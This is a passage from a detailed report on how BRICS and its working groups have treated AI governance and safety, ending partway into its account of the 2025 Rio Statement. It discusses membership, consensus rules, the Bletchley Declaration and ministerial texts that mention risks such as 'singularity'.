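# AI Safety in BRICS and Other Emerging-Economy Forums

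## How BRICS works, and what "AI safety" can mean

BRICS is an intergovernmental group of large emerging economies whose name combines the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, and in July 2025 they issued a separate text on it, the Rio Statement. Whether that counts as work on AI safety depends partly on what such a group can decide and partly on what "safety" means.

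### Members, partners and the chair

Goldman Sachs economist Jim O'Neill coined "BRIC" in a 2001 research paper on the growth of Brazil, Russia, India and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the BRICS Group and Why Is It Expanding?* The four countries' foreign ministers first met in September 2006, as Chellaney recalls in *The BRICS at 20* (2026), and Russia hosted the first leaders' summit in June 2009. South Africa joined in 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates became members in January 2024, and Indonesia a year later. Argentina was also invited but declined.

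That makes ten members. Official lists usually have eleven because they include Saudi Arabia, which the BRICS leaders invited in 2023. Ten is the safer number, since Saudi Arabia has never clearly accepted. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*, from the website of Brazil's 2025 chairmanship, opens with "ten countries" and then lists eleven. In May 2026, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that the Kingdom was attending a BRICS foreign ministers' meeting "as an invited country", and the Indian broadcaster NDTV counted "all ten member states" at the same meeting. In September 2026, the South African Presidency counted Saudi Arabia among the full members in *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India*.

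BRICS also has ten partner countries: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. BRICS leaders created the partner status at their October 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia. Partners attend summit sessions and foreign ministers' meetings and may endorse the final documents, but they have no vote. In *Life After Expansion*, a South African Institute of International Affairs study of how the group works internally, Dória and de Carvalho (2025) describe the category as a compromise between China and Russia, which wanted a larger BRICS, and Brazil and India, which had doubts. The second tier slowed the growth of full membership.

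The chair passes to another member every 1 January, currently in the order of the letters in the name "BRICS". Brazil held it in 2025, India holds it in 2026 and China takes over in 2027. Who holds the chair matters more than in most international bodies because BRICS has no founding treaty, budget of its own or permanent secretariat. The chair organises the year's meetings, pays for them and sets the priorities. Brazil made AI governance one of its six priorities, and AI took a prominent place on the agenda "for the first time", as D'Auria reported in *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*.

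Each chair may also create new bodies, but the group has no rules for merging or closing old ones. In 2025 a council of BRICS think tanks counted 184 cooperation mechanisms, or 126 after merging overlapping ones. The public record is incomplete. The websites of India's 2021 and South Africa's 2023 chairmanships have disappeared. The members have never published the group's general terms of reference, so Dória and de Carvalho had to learn what was in them from interviews with Brazilian officials. Failing to find documents from a BRICS body that deals with AI is therefore only weak evidence that the body did nothing.

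### From working group to leaders' declaration

Most BRICS business starts in a working group, a standing meeting of officials or experts from the member states. One on small and medium-sized enterprises is a useful example because its terms of reference are public. In June 2024 Chinese representatives presented a concept note for the group to an advisory body on industrial policy. Industry ministers endorsed the idea in August, and the leaders endorsed it at Kazan in October. Ministers' draft texts follow the same route. In May 2022 officials from the working group on information and communication technology discussed a draft declaration for communications ministers, according to *The 1st Meeting of BRICS Working Group on ICT Cooperation Held* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The sherpas, senior officials who act for each leader, work above the ministries. They collect contributions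 from their ministries and steer the draft that the leaders will adopt.

The enterprise group has modest powers. It can write its own work plan, hold seminars, commission joint research, start pilot projects and revise its own terms of reference. Its first listed task is to carry out what summits and ministers have already agreed. It reports to the industry ministers, and members contribute money and staff to its projects voluntarily. It has no authority over any company or national regulator. A BRICS working group on AI with similar terms could draft a common method for testing models but could not require laboratories to use it.

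At every rung the members decide by consensus. Any one of them can block a joint declaration, as The Pioneer noted in *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). Dória and de Carvalho think "veto" is too simple a word for this. Brazil disliked the enlargement of 2023 and still gave way, under pressure from other heads of state and for fear of isolation. In their account the rule mostly pushes members towards the lowest common denominator, and it does so by three routes:

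- Members drop the issue. BRICS does not discuss the border dispute between India and China.
- They dilute the wording. In 2025 China and Russia backed Brazil's and India's "aspirations" to a larger part in the work of the United Nations, which falls short of endorsing permanent seats for them on the Security Council.
- They keep negotiating for years. On cross-border payments the leaders went from a brief instruction to finance ministers in 2023 to detailed objectives and a technical report in 2025.

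BRICS members sometimes fail to reach agreement in time, as in April 2025, when the foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement. The BRICS New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 nearly failed too, because Iran and the United Arab Emirates were on opposite sides of the conflict in the Gulf. *BRICS reaches consensus on joint statement after marathon negotiations* (Jacob, 2026) reports that negotiators talked until 4 a.m. on the day the summit opened. *BRICS agrees to joint declaration in test of unity despite Mideast tensions* (Singh, Acharya and Sharma, 2026) cites four sources who said the text would condemn unilateral aggression and probably name no country.

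A sentence about catastrophic AI risk in a BRICS leaders' declaration would mean that every member government was willing to accept it. Readers can conclude much less from its absence, because one government may have objected, the members may have preferred to leave the matter to another forum, or nobody may have raised it.

A BRICS declaration is a political promise with no treaty behind it, so it is hard to see what a member would breach by ignoring it. BRICS also has no formal system for checking whether members do what they said. By contrast, the New Development Bank, which the five original members founded by treaty in 2014, has voting shares, an office that evaluates its work and more than $30 billion in disbursements. Formal arrangements don't always get used, though. The members set up a $100 billion emergency reserve in the same year and have never drawn on it. India's prime minister,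 Narendra Modi, seems to regard the lack of follow-up as a weakness. At the 2026 summit he proposed a digital register that would show the responsible authority, deadline and progress for every BRICS decision.

### Two senses of "AI safety"

In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty attacks. For example, it includes preventing a model from giving someone with little training enough guidance to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. This work centres on a small number of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

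In its broad sense, "AI safety" covers any harm from AI, including bias, fraud, false information, job loss and misuse of data. For example, a bank's lending software might reject sound applicants from a poor district because it was trained on records from a time when the bank seldom lent there. This kind of harm doesn't require a frontier model, and it builds up through many individual decisions. The remedies are measures like consumer law, data protection and audits of many ordinary systems.

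Governments use both senses, often within a page of each other, as in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The third paragraph lists "safety" among many concerns, including fairness, privacy and bias. In the next paragraph, the governments address the "particular safety risks" of frontier AI and warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A minister who reports that a forum "discussed AI safety" could therefore mean either sense.

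Texts from the Global South, a loose political name for developing and emerging countries, often use the terms "digital sovereignty" and "capacity-building". Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to set its own rules for data and technology and to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers. BRICS Brasil lists it among the aims of the BRICS working group on information and communication technology. Capacity-building is help for countries to gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to build, use and regulate AI. Demand for it extends beyond the Global South, since the Bletchley governments also welcomed policies to strengthen it in developing countries.

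Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Official texts often call such models open-source. These models appeal to governments that worry about dependence on foreign suppliers, because a supplier cannot switch off a copy that already runs on a local machine. But this also makes safety in the narrow sense harder, because the developer cannot recall the copy or stop a user from removing its safeguards.

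### Five questions, tried on the Bletchley Declaration

Loose vocabulary and non-binding texts make forums hard to compare. Five questions give a common measure:

1. Do the governments name severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control or mass-casualty attacks?
2. Do they require anyone to test models?
3. Do they provide for the reporting of incidents, so that others learn when a system has caused harm or nearly done so?
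4. Do they create a body that evaluates models?
5. Is any commitment binding, or does anyone verify it?

The Bletchley Declaration is the natural text to test them on. It was the first international text to centre on frontier risks, and the UK government (2023) announced it as a "world-first agreement". If any text does well on the measure, this one should.

The governments clearly address severe risks, including deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. They say that nobody fully understands the capabilities behind these risks, and they are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

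The governments give safety testing a good deal of attention in the declaration, but they don't require companies to do it. They affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and they mention safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They also put tools for safety testing on their own agenda.

There is no provision for reporting incidents. In the closest sentence, the governments encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, which does not cover disclosing what has already gone wrong.

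The governments resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to develop "relevant public sector capability" in their own countries. Either commitment might lead to an institution that evaluates models, but the declaration does not create one.

Nothing in the text is binding, and nobody verifies whether governments follow it. The governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage", and they add "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in about two pages. They also allow that approaches may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks, a reservation that would fit in any BRICS declaration.

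The Bletchley Declaration, the best-known international text on frontier risk, gets a yes on only one of the five questions, with some credit for its language on testing. It sets a standard for naming severe risks, but a BRICS statement that requires no tests and binds nobody is no weaker than Bletchley on those two points.

Several BRICS governments have already met that standard elsewhere. The declaration carries a list of the countries represented at the summit, and the countries attending agreed to the text, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In that sense the present members divide evenly:

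| Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Russia |
| China | South Africa |
| India | Egypt |
| Indonesia | Ethiopia |
| United Arab Emirates | Iran |

Saudi Arabia also signed, as did Nigeria, the only partner country to do so. Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates had not yet joined BRICS at the time. Countries missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign, because Britain convened the meeting and those that did not attend had no occasion to agree or disagree. Still, five of today's ten members have accepted in writing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. If a later BRICS text omits this risk, those five governments will have known about it.

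The five questions have their own bias because they come from the narrow sense of safety, and using them alone would mean judging every forum by that sense. Governments that worry chiefly about fraud, biased systems or dependence on foreign suppliers might do serious work on all of these and still get a "no" on every question. A fair account of each forum must therefore also record which risks its members put first, in their own order and words. At Bletchley, these were misuse and loss of control of frontier AI. The later summits in the series, up to India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026, need the same check, because a forum can change its priorities while still using the same name for them.

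## The BRICS working groups that deal with AI

BRICS has had a group with "AI" in its name since 2023, and several other bodies discuss AI alongside trade, factories or telephone networks. On the public record, none has produced a safety test, a technical standard or a scheme for reporting accidents with advanced AI. They came closest to addressing safety in the narrow sense in September 2024, when the communications ministers listed "singularity" among their concerns about AI.

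### The AI Study Group

China's president, Xi Jinping, announced the AI Study Group at the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, telling the other leaders that the members had agreed to launch it "at an early date". *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence* (Moyo, 2023) reports that Xi wanted the members to use the group to exchange more information and technology, "jointly fend off risks", and develop governance frameworks and standards "with broad-based consensus". His aim was to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

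Xi did not identify the risks. "Controllable" might refer to the danger of AI systems escaping human control, but it could as easily mean technology that a government can run without depending on a foreign supplier. Mahrenbach and Papa, in *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too* (2024), took the passage on standards as a sign that China wanted binding standards, which it prefers at home. That seems to read a lot into a sentence about broad consensus, and the group is not known to have issued any binding rule since.

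The group belongs to the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, through which members cooperate on telecommunications research. The institute has a central council, and each country names a national body as its branch. Accounts differ on when the institute began. Moyo gives 2016, but the BRICS communications ministers were still endorsing a model for the council in 2018. Souto's *BRICS advances debate on fair access to information technologies in outer space*, an article on the website of Brazil's 2025 chairmanship, dates the proposal for a future-networks body to 2019. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the council still had to discuss its work plan and whether to have a permanent secretariat in May 2022.

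The AI group also developed slowly. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, traces it to the sixth and seventh meetings of the communications ministers, in 2020 and 2021. Xi was therefore giving political support to work the ministers had already begun.

A year after his speech, the AI study group had barely started work. BRICS's *Declaration of the 10th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting* (2024) lists four study groups under the institute's council, on AI, next-generation communications, the internet in industry and electromagnetic radiation. The terms of reference of all four were still drafts, and the ministers urged the groups to "start work immediately". Three weeks later, China Daily (2024) wrote that BRICS had set up the AI group the year before and that observers expected it to have "a pivotal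 role in shaping AI policies". The council eventually adopted the terms and nominated chairs and vice-chairs, which the ministers welcomed in June 2025 in BRICS's *Declaration of the 11th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting* (2025).

Souto attributes the delay to the need for each member to choose a national institution to do the work. Brazil picked CPQD, a telecommunications research centre, but other countries asked for more time to decide which of their agencies was suitable. Souto does not mention disagreement about AI as a cause.

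The leaders gave the group little guidance. BRICS's *Johannesburg II Declaration* (2023), adopted at the summit where Xi spoke, does not mention AI in its passages on the digital economy, industrial technology and the security of information and communication technology (ICT). According to Jiang's summary of the 2024 Kazan declaration, the leaders encouraged further consultation on AI, partly through "deeper practical cooperation" in the institute. They also backed a key role for the United Nations and pointed to new opportunities for economic development. The summary includes no safety task for the institute.

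It is hard to establish what the study group has done since. Web searches in English, Chinese, Russian and Portuguese found neither the text of its terms of reference nor any minutes, reports or standards under its name, but they did not cover the institute's own website, where such papers might be. Jiang's team describe the group's field as key technologies, algorithms, standards and application scenarios. They credit it with joint research but cite no publication, although they study BRICS professionally and had good reason to mention a success. The group may well be doing unpublished work, and it has had terms of reference only since 2025, but three years after Xi's speech there is no public sign of the governance frameworks he described.

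The best-documented AI event linked to the institute is a workshop that its China branch held at the 2025 AI for Good summit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, runs the summit. AI for Good's *Global AI convergence in action* describes a session made up mostly of applied projects and product demonstrations. Branch staff presented work on drone control, a teaching programme, a platform that pools datasets, models and computing power, and a smartphone system that tracks body movement. Companies showed a pet robot, a car assistant and an energy-saving heating system. An ITU official spoke about technical standards and mentioned guidance on deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos).

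One talk dealt directly with safety. Naying Hu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, explained how Chinese companies handle AI safety, security and governance. The talk was useful, but it covered practice in one country and a national branch arranged the event, so it doesn't count as joint work by the members.

### "Singularity" on a list

The study group is a small part of the BRICS work on ICT, which centres on the ICT working group. That working group helps carry out the communications ministers' decisions. The ministers adopted a declaration in September 2024 at Innopolis, in Russia's Tatarstan region, and 13 of its 51 paragraphs concern AI. We found no fuller BRICS ministerial text on AI.

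Most of those paragraphs deal with access and growth. The ministers supported the right of all countries to develop and use AI "on an equal basis", asked the international community to help developing countries build capacity, and wanted small firms to adopt AI faster. They promoted "safe, reliable, secure AI for all" but did not explain how to check whether a system was safe.

In paragraph 20, the ministers expressed concern about privacy, generative AI, information manipulation, algorithmic bias, human-robot interaction, unemployment, "effects of autonomy, and singularity among others". The mention of singularity is surprising in a text that also covers satellite orbits and broadband. The term refers to a hypothetical point at which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer follow or control what happens.

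The sentence carries some weight because BRICS works by consensus. Five of the nine BRICS members at the time (Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran) had not signed the Bletchley Declaration, but their communications ministries accepted wording that includes at least one extreme outcome of AI. This makes it harder to argue that such risks concern only the countries Britain invited to Bletchley.

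The ministers did not define singularity, explain how it might come about, or say how likely or serious it was. The Bletchley governments had been more specific about the harm they feared. The Innopolis list reads as if several delegations had each added an item. Its order weakly suggests that privacy and manipulated information came to mind before loss of control.

As a remedy, the ministers proposed "regular consultations on AI topics", either directly between members or through the AI Study Group. In the same declaration, they told the group to begin work.

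The communications ministers were just as cautious about joint rules. They "noted" a Russian plan for an alliance of AI companies, a Chinese initiative for an AI cooperation centre, and the Russian AI Code of Ethics. In diplomatic drafting, to note something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. Earlier in 2024, Mahrenbach and Papa had observed that an ethical framework for AI was on Russia's agenda for the year, but they were unsure the members would agree to one. Jiang records that Russia proposed BRICS guidelines on AI ethics and security, both to the science ministers and at the Kazan summit. The communications ministers did not go beyond mentioning Russia's own code, whose principles they described as recommendations.

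### Satellites under Brazil, networks under India

Eight months later, the ministers' declaration of June 2025 did not repeat the list of AI risks or name any others. Brazil organised the 2025 ICT work under four headings: universal and meaningful connectivity, space sustainability, environmental sustainability, and digital ecosystems. AI received one of the declaration's 41 paragraphs, under digital ecosystems. In it the ministers encouraged cooperation "to harness Artificial Intelligence (AI) for good and for all" and took note of members' initiatives to spread the technology.

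Brazil's main concern was unequal access. BRICS's *Cooperation in Information and Communication Technologies (ICTs) Working Group Issues Note* (2025), the year's background paper, opens with worries about technology's effect on society and the economy, "especially because resources are not always equitably distributed". It adds that many people lack even basic technology.

The year's most prominent outcome concerned satellites. Souto reported that Daniel Cavalcanti, who chaired the working group, called space sustainability "possibly the greatest achievement of the Brazilian presidency". Companies now launch hundreds of low-orbit satellites, and Cavalcanti thought the ITU had no clear mandate to regulate them. He wanted to stop the first companies from occupying all the useful space. The ministers annexed a white paper on the problem to their declaration. In the white paper, AI appears only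 as a tool for predicting how satellites will behave, in a study by the Saudi and Brazilian telecommunications regulators.

This white paper is a good guide to what the working group could do about AI. It sets out a shared problem, gives regulators eight topics to consider and identifies the ITU meetings at which members could press their case together. The Brazilian presidency drafted it and it is not binding, but the ministers agreed to work "in accordance with" its guidelines. The group's procedures would have allowed a similar annex on how to test advanced AI models. Brazil probably had less reason to seek one because it was preparing a separate AI text for the leaders, the Rio Statement, which followed a month later.

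India brought AI back into the working group's programme in 2026. The group met online in May, when officials discussed digital divides, innovation and capacity-building, according to News On AIR's *India hosts second BRICS ICT Working Group meeting under 2026 Presidency* (2026). India also presented a plan for BRICS training centres in digital and telecommunications skills. In August the delegates met in Pune for three days. Their agenda covered AI, next-generation communications and the integration of digital ecosystems, as Outlook Business reported in *AI, digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026). TV BRICS's *India pushes deeper digital cooperation as BRICS members discuss next-generation networks* (2026) presents India's themes as AI, future communications and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as government identity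 and payment platforms.

The communications ministers also met in Pune that month, under India's minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia. Outlook Business's *Innovation must remain sustainable, people-centric* (2026) reports that he grouped AI with satellite communications, cloud computing and new networks as technologies that were changing economies and societies, and that he wanted innovation to stay "secure, sustainable and people-centric". News On AIR's *Union Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia chairs 12th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting in Pune* (2026) reports his vision of a "resilient, trusted" future. These were a chair's opening remarks and did not commit the other ministers to anything. No text that the ministers adopted in Pune has appeared in the press coverage, so it is unclear whether they restored any of the concerns from Innopolis.

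The group has worked more steadily on child protection than on any risk from AI. In 2024 the ministers expressed concern about the online exploitation of children and content that harms their health and growth. They saw a need for a BRICS initiative that would serve as a platform for exchanging knowledge and good practice, and asked the working group to develop it. In 2025 they acknowledged progress, including on new mechanisms for cooperation. Officials discussed proposals again in May 2026.

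This is safety work in the broad sense, and it continued through two changes of chair. The measures are modest: digital skills, awareness campaigns, prevention, and closer contact with web hosting companies. They cover the whole online environment, and the ministers did not single out AI systems such as chatbots or image generators. Still, the ministers identified a harm, assigned it to a named body and returned to it the next year, which has not happened with AI risk.

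### Industry, security, finance and science

Outside the communications ministries, BRICS bodies mostly treat AI as a tool for modernising the economy. The BRICS Partnership on New Industrial Revolution, under the industry ministers, has one working group on digital transformation and another on intelligent manufacturing and robotics. BRICS's *Terms of Reference of the Digital Transformation of Industry Working Group* lists AI with cloud computing and data analytics as an indispensable means to "productivity, efficiency, and innovation". BRICS's *Terms of Reference of the Intelligent Manufacturing and Robotics Working Group* similarly describes robotics as a core technology of industrialisation. The opening statements of purpose are about growth rather than safety, which in a robotics group would naturally include accidents on the factory floor.

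The partnership's innovation centre in the Chinese city of Xiamen offers training and scholarships. China Daily pictured participants in a BRICS training programme on AI "technology and governance" there in September 2024. The programme's title shows that it covered governance but gives little indication of what the trainees learned.

BRICS work on small business and trade has similar priorities. In a concept note submitted to a BRICS working group on small firms in 2024, Russia began its case for using AI in trade and investment with the economic benefits. It cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could add about 1.2% a year to economic output by 2030, and a forecast that the world AI market would grow from $428 billion in 2022 to about $2 trillion in 2030. The programme of a BRICS forum on AI under Brazil's chairmanship has sessions on the data economy, training, modernising industry and supporting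 small companies.

A separate science group, easily confused with the communications ministries' ICT group, deals with ICT and high-performance computing. More than 30 representatives attended its seventh meeting, in Shanghai in July 2023. Jiang Chenglong's *AI to play key role in scientific collaboration* (2023) describes researchers combining AI with powerful computers to study global problems.

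The BRICS working group on security in the use of ICTs also deals with a subject that overlaps directly with frontier AI risk. The group follows a roadmap of practical cooperation. In the Johannesburg declaration, the leaders called for legal frameworks between members in the same field and expressed concern about the growing scale and complexity of criminal misuse of digital technology. Cybersecurity was also one of the two fields that most troubled the governments at Bletchley. Because the group already brings security officials together, it would be a natural place to discuss AI systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The leaders did not give it that task in 2023, and no later evidence has turned up that it took up the subject.

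In finance, the leaders supported continued work on information security, financial technology and payments. They backed proposed initiatives to improve cybersecurity, including sharing knowledge and experience. Here too, the aim is to protect banks and payment systems from attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. The leaders did not make the connection in the 2023 text, but regular exchanges about cyberattacks could become a model for reporting AI incidents, since both depend on institutions disclosing their failures to one another.

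The science academies took up AI under India's chairmanship in 2026, when the Indian National Science Academy hosted an online forum on "Using AI for Sustainable Development and Strengthening Global South Cooperation". Academies from seven other BRICS members and three partner countries (Belarus, Nigeria and Vietnam) took part, according to BioSpectrum India's *10 countries come together to draw up roadmap for Global South* (2026). In June the academies were working on a joint declaration on "responsible and equitable AI development". We have not found the final wording, so this phrase is the best available guide to its content. It suggests a focus on fairness and access, although "responsible" could cover much more.

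| Body | Year | Parent | Remit on AI | Outputs | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Study Group | Announced 2023; terms adopted by June 2025 | Council of the Institute of Future Networks | Technologies, algorithms, standards, applications | No publication found | None found |
| ICT working group | Meetings in 2022, 2025 and 2026 | Communications ministers | AI as part of digital policy | Preparation of ministers' declarations; space white paper | List of AI risks in 2024, none in 2025; child protection in both |
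| Industry groups on digital transformation and on robotics | Undated terms of reference | Partnership on New Industrial Revolution | Productivity and modern manufacturing | Terms of reference; the partnership also offers training | Governance in the title of one training programme |
| Science group on ICT and high-performance computing | Seventh meeting in 2023 | Science cooperation | AI and computing for research | Expert meetings | None found |
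| Working group on security in the use of ICTs | Active in 2023 | Political and security cooperation | None stated in 2023 | Roadmap of practical cooperation | Security of digital systems, without reference to AI |
| Finance work on information security and financial technology | Active in 2023 | Economic and financial cooperation | None stated in 2023 | Proposed cybersecurity initiatives | Protection of financial systems, without reference to AI |
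| Science Academy Forum | 2026 | National science academies | AI for sustainable development | Joint declaration in preparation in June 2026 | "Responsible and equitable" development |

### A critical assessment from Shanghai

The most detailed recent assessment of this work comes from China. Jiang Tianjiao, deputy director of Fudan University's centre for BRICS studies, led the team that wrote it for a forum at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, in July 2026. They want BRICS to do much more on AI and believe that some Western countries are suppressing its members' development. But they write that the members' approaches to AI governance "remain uncoordinated" and that the members lack "a unified understanding of the potential risks".

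Part of the problem, in their account, is that national rules have developed differently. Brazil builds on its data protection law. India prefers non-binding principles and lets companies try out new systems under supervision before it legislates. Russia combines general principles in law with legal experiments in chosen sectors. BRICS has no arrangement for members to recognise each other's checks, even for data. It has nothing comparable to the European Union's data protection regulation or the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's privacy rules for cross-border data.

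Dependence on foreign technology also divides the members. According to Jiang's team, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rely heavily on Western suppliers while trying to limit the risk. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt are looking for alternatives, and sanctions have pushed Russia and Iran towards self-sufficiency. When Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42, the US government required G42 to give up equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms. The team conclude that these differences hinder joint purchasing and shared computing power. The differences would presumably complicate joint testing too, because a common laboratory needs hardware and models that every member is willing and able to use.

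The members differ just as widely in basic capacity. About 55% of Ethiopia's people had electricity in 2022, and about a quarter use the internet, compared with nearly everyone in the United Arab Emirates. China accounted for 61.1% of the world's AI patents in 2022, and the other members' shares were small. A common position on frontier models would have to suit both a country that builds them and one where many people still lack electricity.

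Mahrenbach and Papa had identified several of these obstacles two years earlier, including incompatible national rules, a nominal doubling of membership, and mistrust between India and China, which had led India to block Chinese apps on security grounds. They also analysed declarations by BRICS leaders and ministers and found that members treated AI mostly as a means to growth, development and inclusion. AI first appeared in a leaders' declaration in 2017, as one area of ICT policy. According to both assessments, one from abroad and one from Shanghai, members have found it easier to agree on hopes for AI than on rules for it.

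Jiang's team propose remedies that would give BRICS a substantial role in AI safety. They want a strategic dialogue committee, permanent working groups on AI governance, and joint research on priority problems that include deepfakes and "the risks of AI losing control". They also recommend common guidelines for AI security assessment and certification, tools for identifying risks across borders, and emergency response platforms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the proposed assessments might cover more than protection against hackers.

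The report calls for some care because several of its proposals would enlarge China's role. It suggests drawing on China's technical strength in explaining how algorithms reach decisions, modelling a BRICS training scheme on China's existing seminars, and building infrastructure through the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. A reader in Delhi or Brasília might see this as Chinese leadership under a BRICS name. But the report's criticisms are more credible because a team that wants to promote BRICS cooperation has little to gain from calling it uncoordinated. The report's table of BRICS members' documents on global AI governance lists only one for BRICS as a group, the Rio Statement. If the AI Study Group had issued a framework or a standard, the table would probably have included it.

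### The five questions at working level

The communications ministers addressed severe AI risks only weakly in 2024, when they listed autonomy and singularity below privacy, manipulated information and bias. They did not mention mass-casualty attacks, and in 2025 they named no AI risks at all. Across the years, they gave far more space to poor connectivity and unequal access.

None of the BRICS working groups that deal with AI requires testing. The closest thing to a plan for it is the Fudan team's guidelines on assessment and certification, which are a proposal from academics.

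*Incidents.* In 2024 the ministers encouraged better "emergency response and notification mechanisms" for digital infrastructure such as networks. A cable failure would fit that description better than an AI model helping someone carry out an attack.

The AI Study Group has a chair and terms of reference, and its scope includes standards. It could in principle agree on methods for evaluating models, but there is no public sign that it has examined any model.

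There are no binding or verified commitments on AI. In 2025 the ministers asked the ICT working group to "fully embrace compromise and consensus building", which suggests officials were finding it hard to agree even on non-binding texts.

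## The 2025 Rio Statement on AI governance

BRICS leaders adopted the Rio Statement at their summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, without waiting for their working groups to produce a position on AI. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) calls it the first consensus document on AI from BRICS leaders. At a little over 2,000 words, it is still the group's fullest position on AI.

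The BRICS leaders' 2025 Rio statement covers more kinds of harm than one might expect from a group so focused on development, including fraud, biased software, job losses and fake videos. It does not mention AI systems escaping human control or helping someone kill large numbers of people.

### How Brazil prepared the text

Brazil set the direction in its plan for the year, BRICS Brasil's *Concept Note of Brazil's Chairship* (2025). The Star's *Brics summit to tackle AI governance, global health and financial reform* (2025) reported on the note in mid-February. Brazil wanted all nations, "not just big corporations", to have a voice in AI rules. Its aims included technology transfer without discrimination, data protection, reliable information, respect for human rights, and action against algorithmic bias. Brazil hoped for "safe" use of AI but did not mention malicious use or artificial general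 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

The sherpas unanimously supported Brazil's six priorities on 26 February, according to Mustafa in *Brasil leads first BRICS Sherpa meeting with unanimous support for its priorities*. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva proposed a leaders' declaration on AI governance "for Development" at the same meeting. He warned that a few countries and companies must not monopolise the technology, according to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato. A day later Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, welcomed a larger BRICS role and said that nobody should reduce AI to a tool for keeping hegemony. Brazil and China therefore entered the negotiations with much the same worry about who would own AI.

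Brazil wanted the AI text to be separate from the summit's long general declaration. Its envoy, quoted in India Writes' *Expanded BRICS will play key role in global governance reforms*, said the text would be "brief and to the point" to make the group's position clear.

Brazil also had more ambitious proposals available in *Policy Insights in Brazil's Leadership Year*, a collection that the Brazilian think tank CEBRI compiled to support the presidency. Its chapter on AI, Mukherjee's *Bridging the AI Divide*, proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Collaborative", a permanent scientific body that would assess AI's risks and benefits as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the climate. It also suggested a BRICS AI Safeguards Initiative. The leaders adopted neither idea, although they did support a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

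From 30 June to 4 July, the sherpas held their last meeting before the summit. On the first day, BRICS Brasil's *BRICS Negotiators To Meet From Today (June 30) in Rio de Janeiro* described the goal as AI used ethically and directed at problems such as poverty, poor education, climate change and disease. At the end of the week, BRICS Brasil's *BRICS negotiators advance declarations on health, climate change, and artificial intelligence* reported that the meeting had laid the groundwork for a declaration.

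Reuters saw a draft just before the summit and focused on a different theme. In *BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use*, Paraguassu (2025) reported that the leaders would call for protection against unauthorised use of AI, to prevent excessive data collection and allow fair payment. This mattered commercially because large technology firms, mostly from rich countries, had resisted paying copyright fees for the material used to train their models. The final text includes all of these points, but in only one of its 21 titled paragraphs.

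Other accounts of the statement emphasise different themes. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), an article for Brazil's public news agency, presents it chiefly as a call to share technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) emphasises inclusiveness, fairness and sustainable development. In a speech quoted in D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, Lula warned against AI as "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires".

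Between February and July, the text expanded to cover AGI, malicious use, human oversight, jobs and the environment. The final version does not include the phrase "human rights", which Brazil had used in its concept note, and refers instead to "fundamental rights" and "the rights and interests of humanity". It is unclear which governments asked for these changes, but the softer language on rights looks like the kind of dilution that consensus tends to produce in BRICS.

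CEBRI credits Brazil with leading the work on the document. D'Auria reported at the close of the summit that the partner countries Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba had also endorsed it.

### Civilian AI only, and institutions first

In the introduction, the leaders limit their guidelines "strictly" to "the use of AI in the non-military domain". This excludes autonomous weapons, software that selects targets, and AI in the command of nuclear forces. The leaders' general declaration, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), also leaves these subjects out of its chapter on peace and security. The chapter's 25 paragraphs cover matters including nuclear risk, weapons in space and cybersecurity, but none mentions AI.

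The leaders gave no reason for limiting the guidelines to non-military uses. Agreement on military AI would have been hard to reach among governments with large armed forces, including Russia, which was at war in Ukraine, and BRICS often drops divisive issues. The limit is also awkward because it depends on how people use a system. The guidelines cover a model that finds weaknesses in software when a company uses it, but not when an army does.

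After the introduction the leaders arrange their guidelines under five headings:

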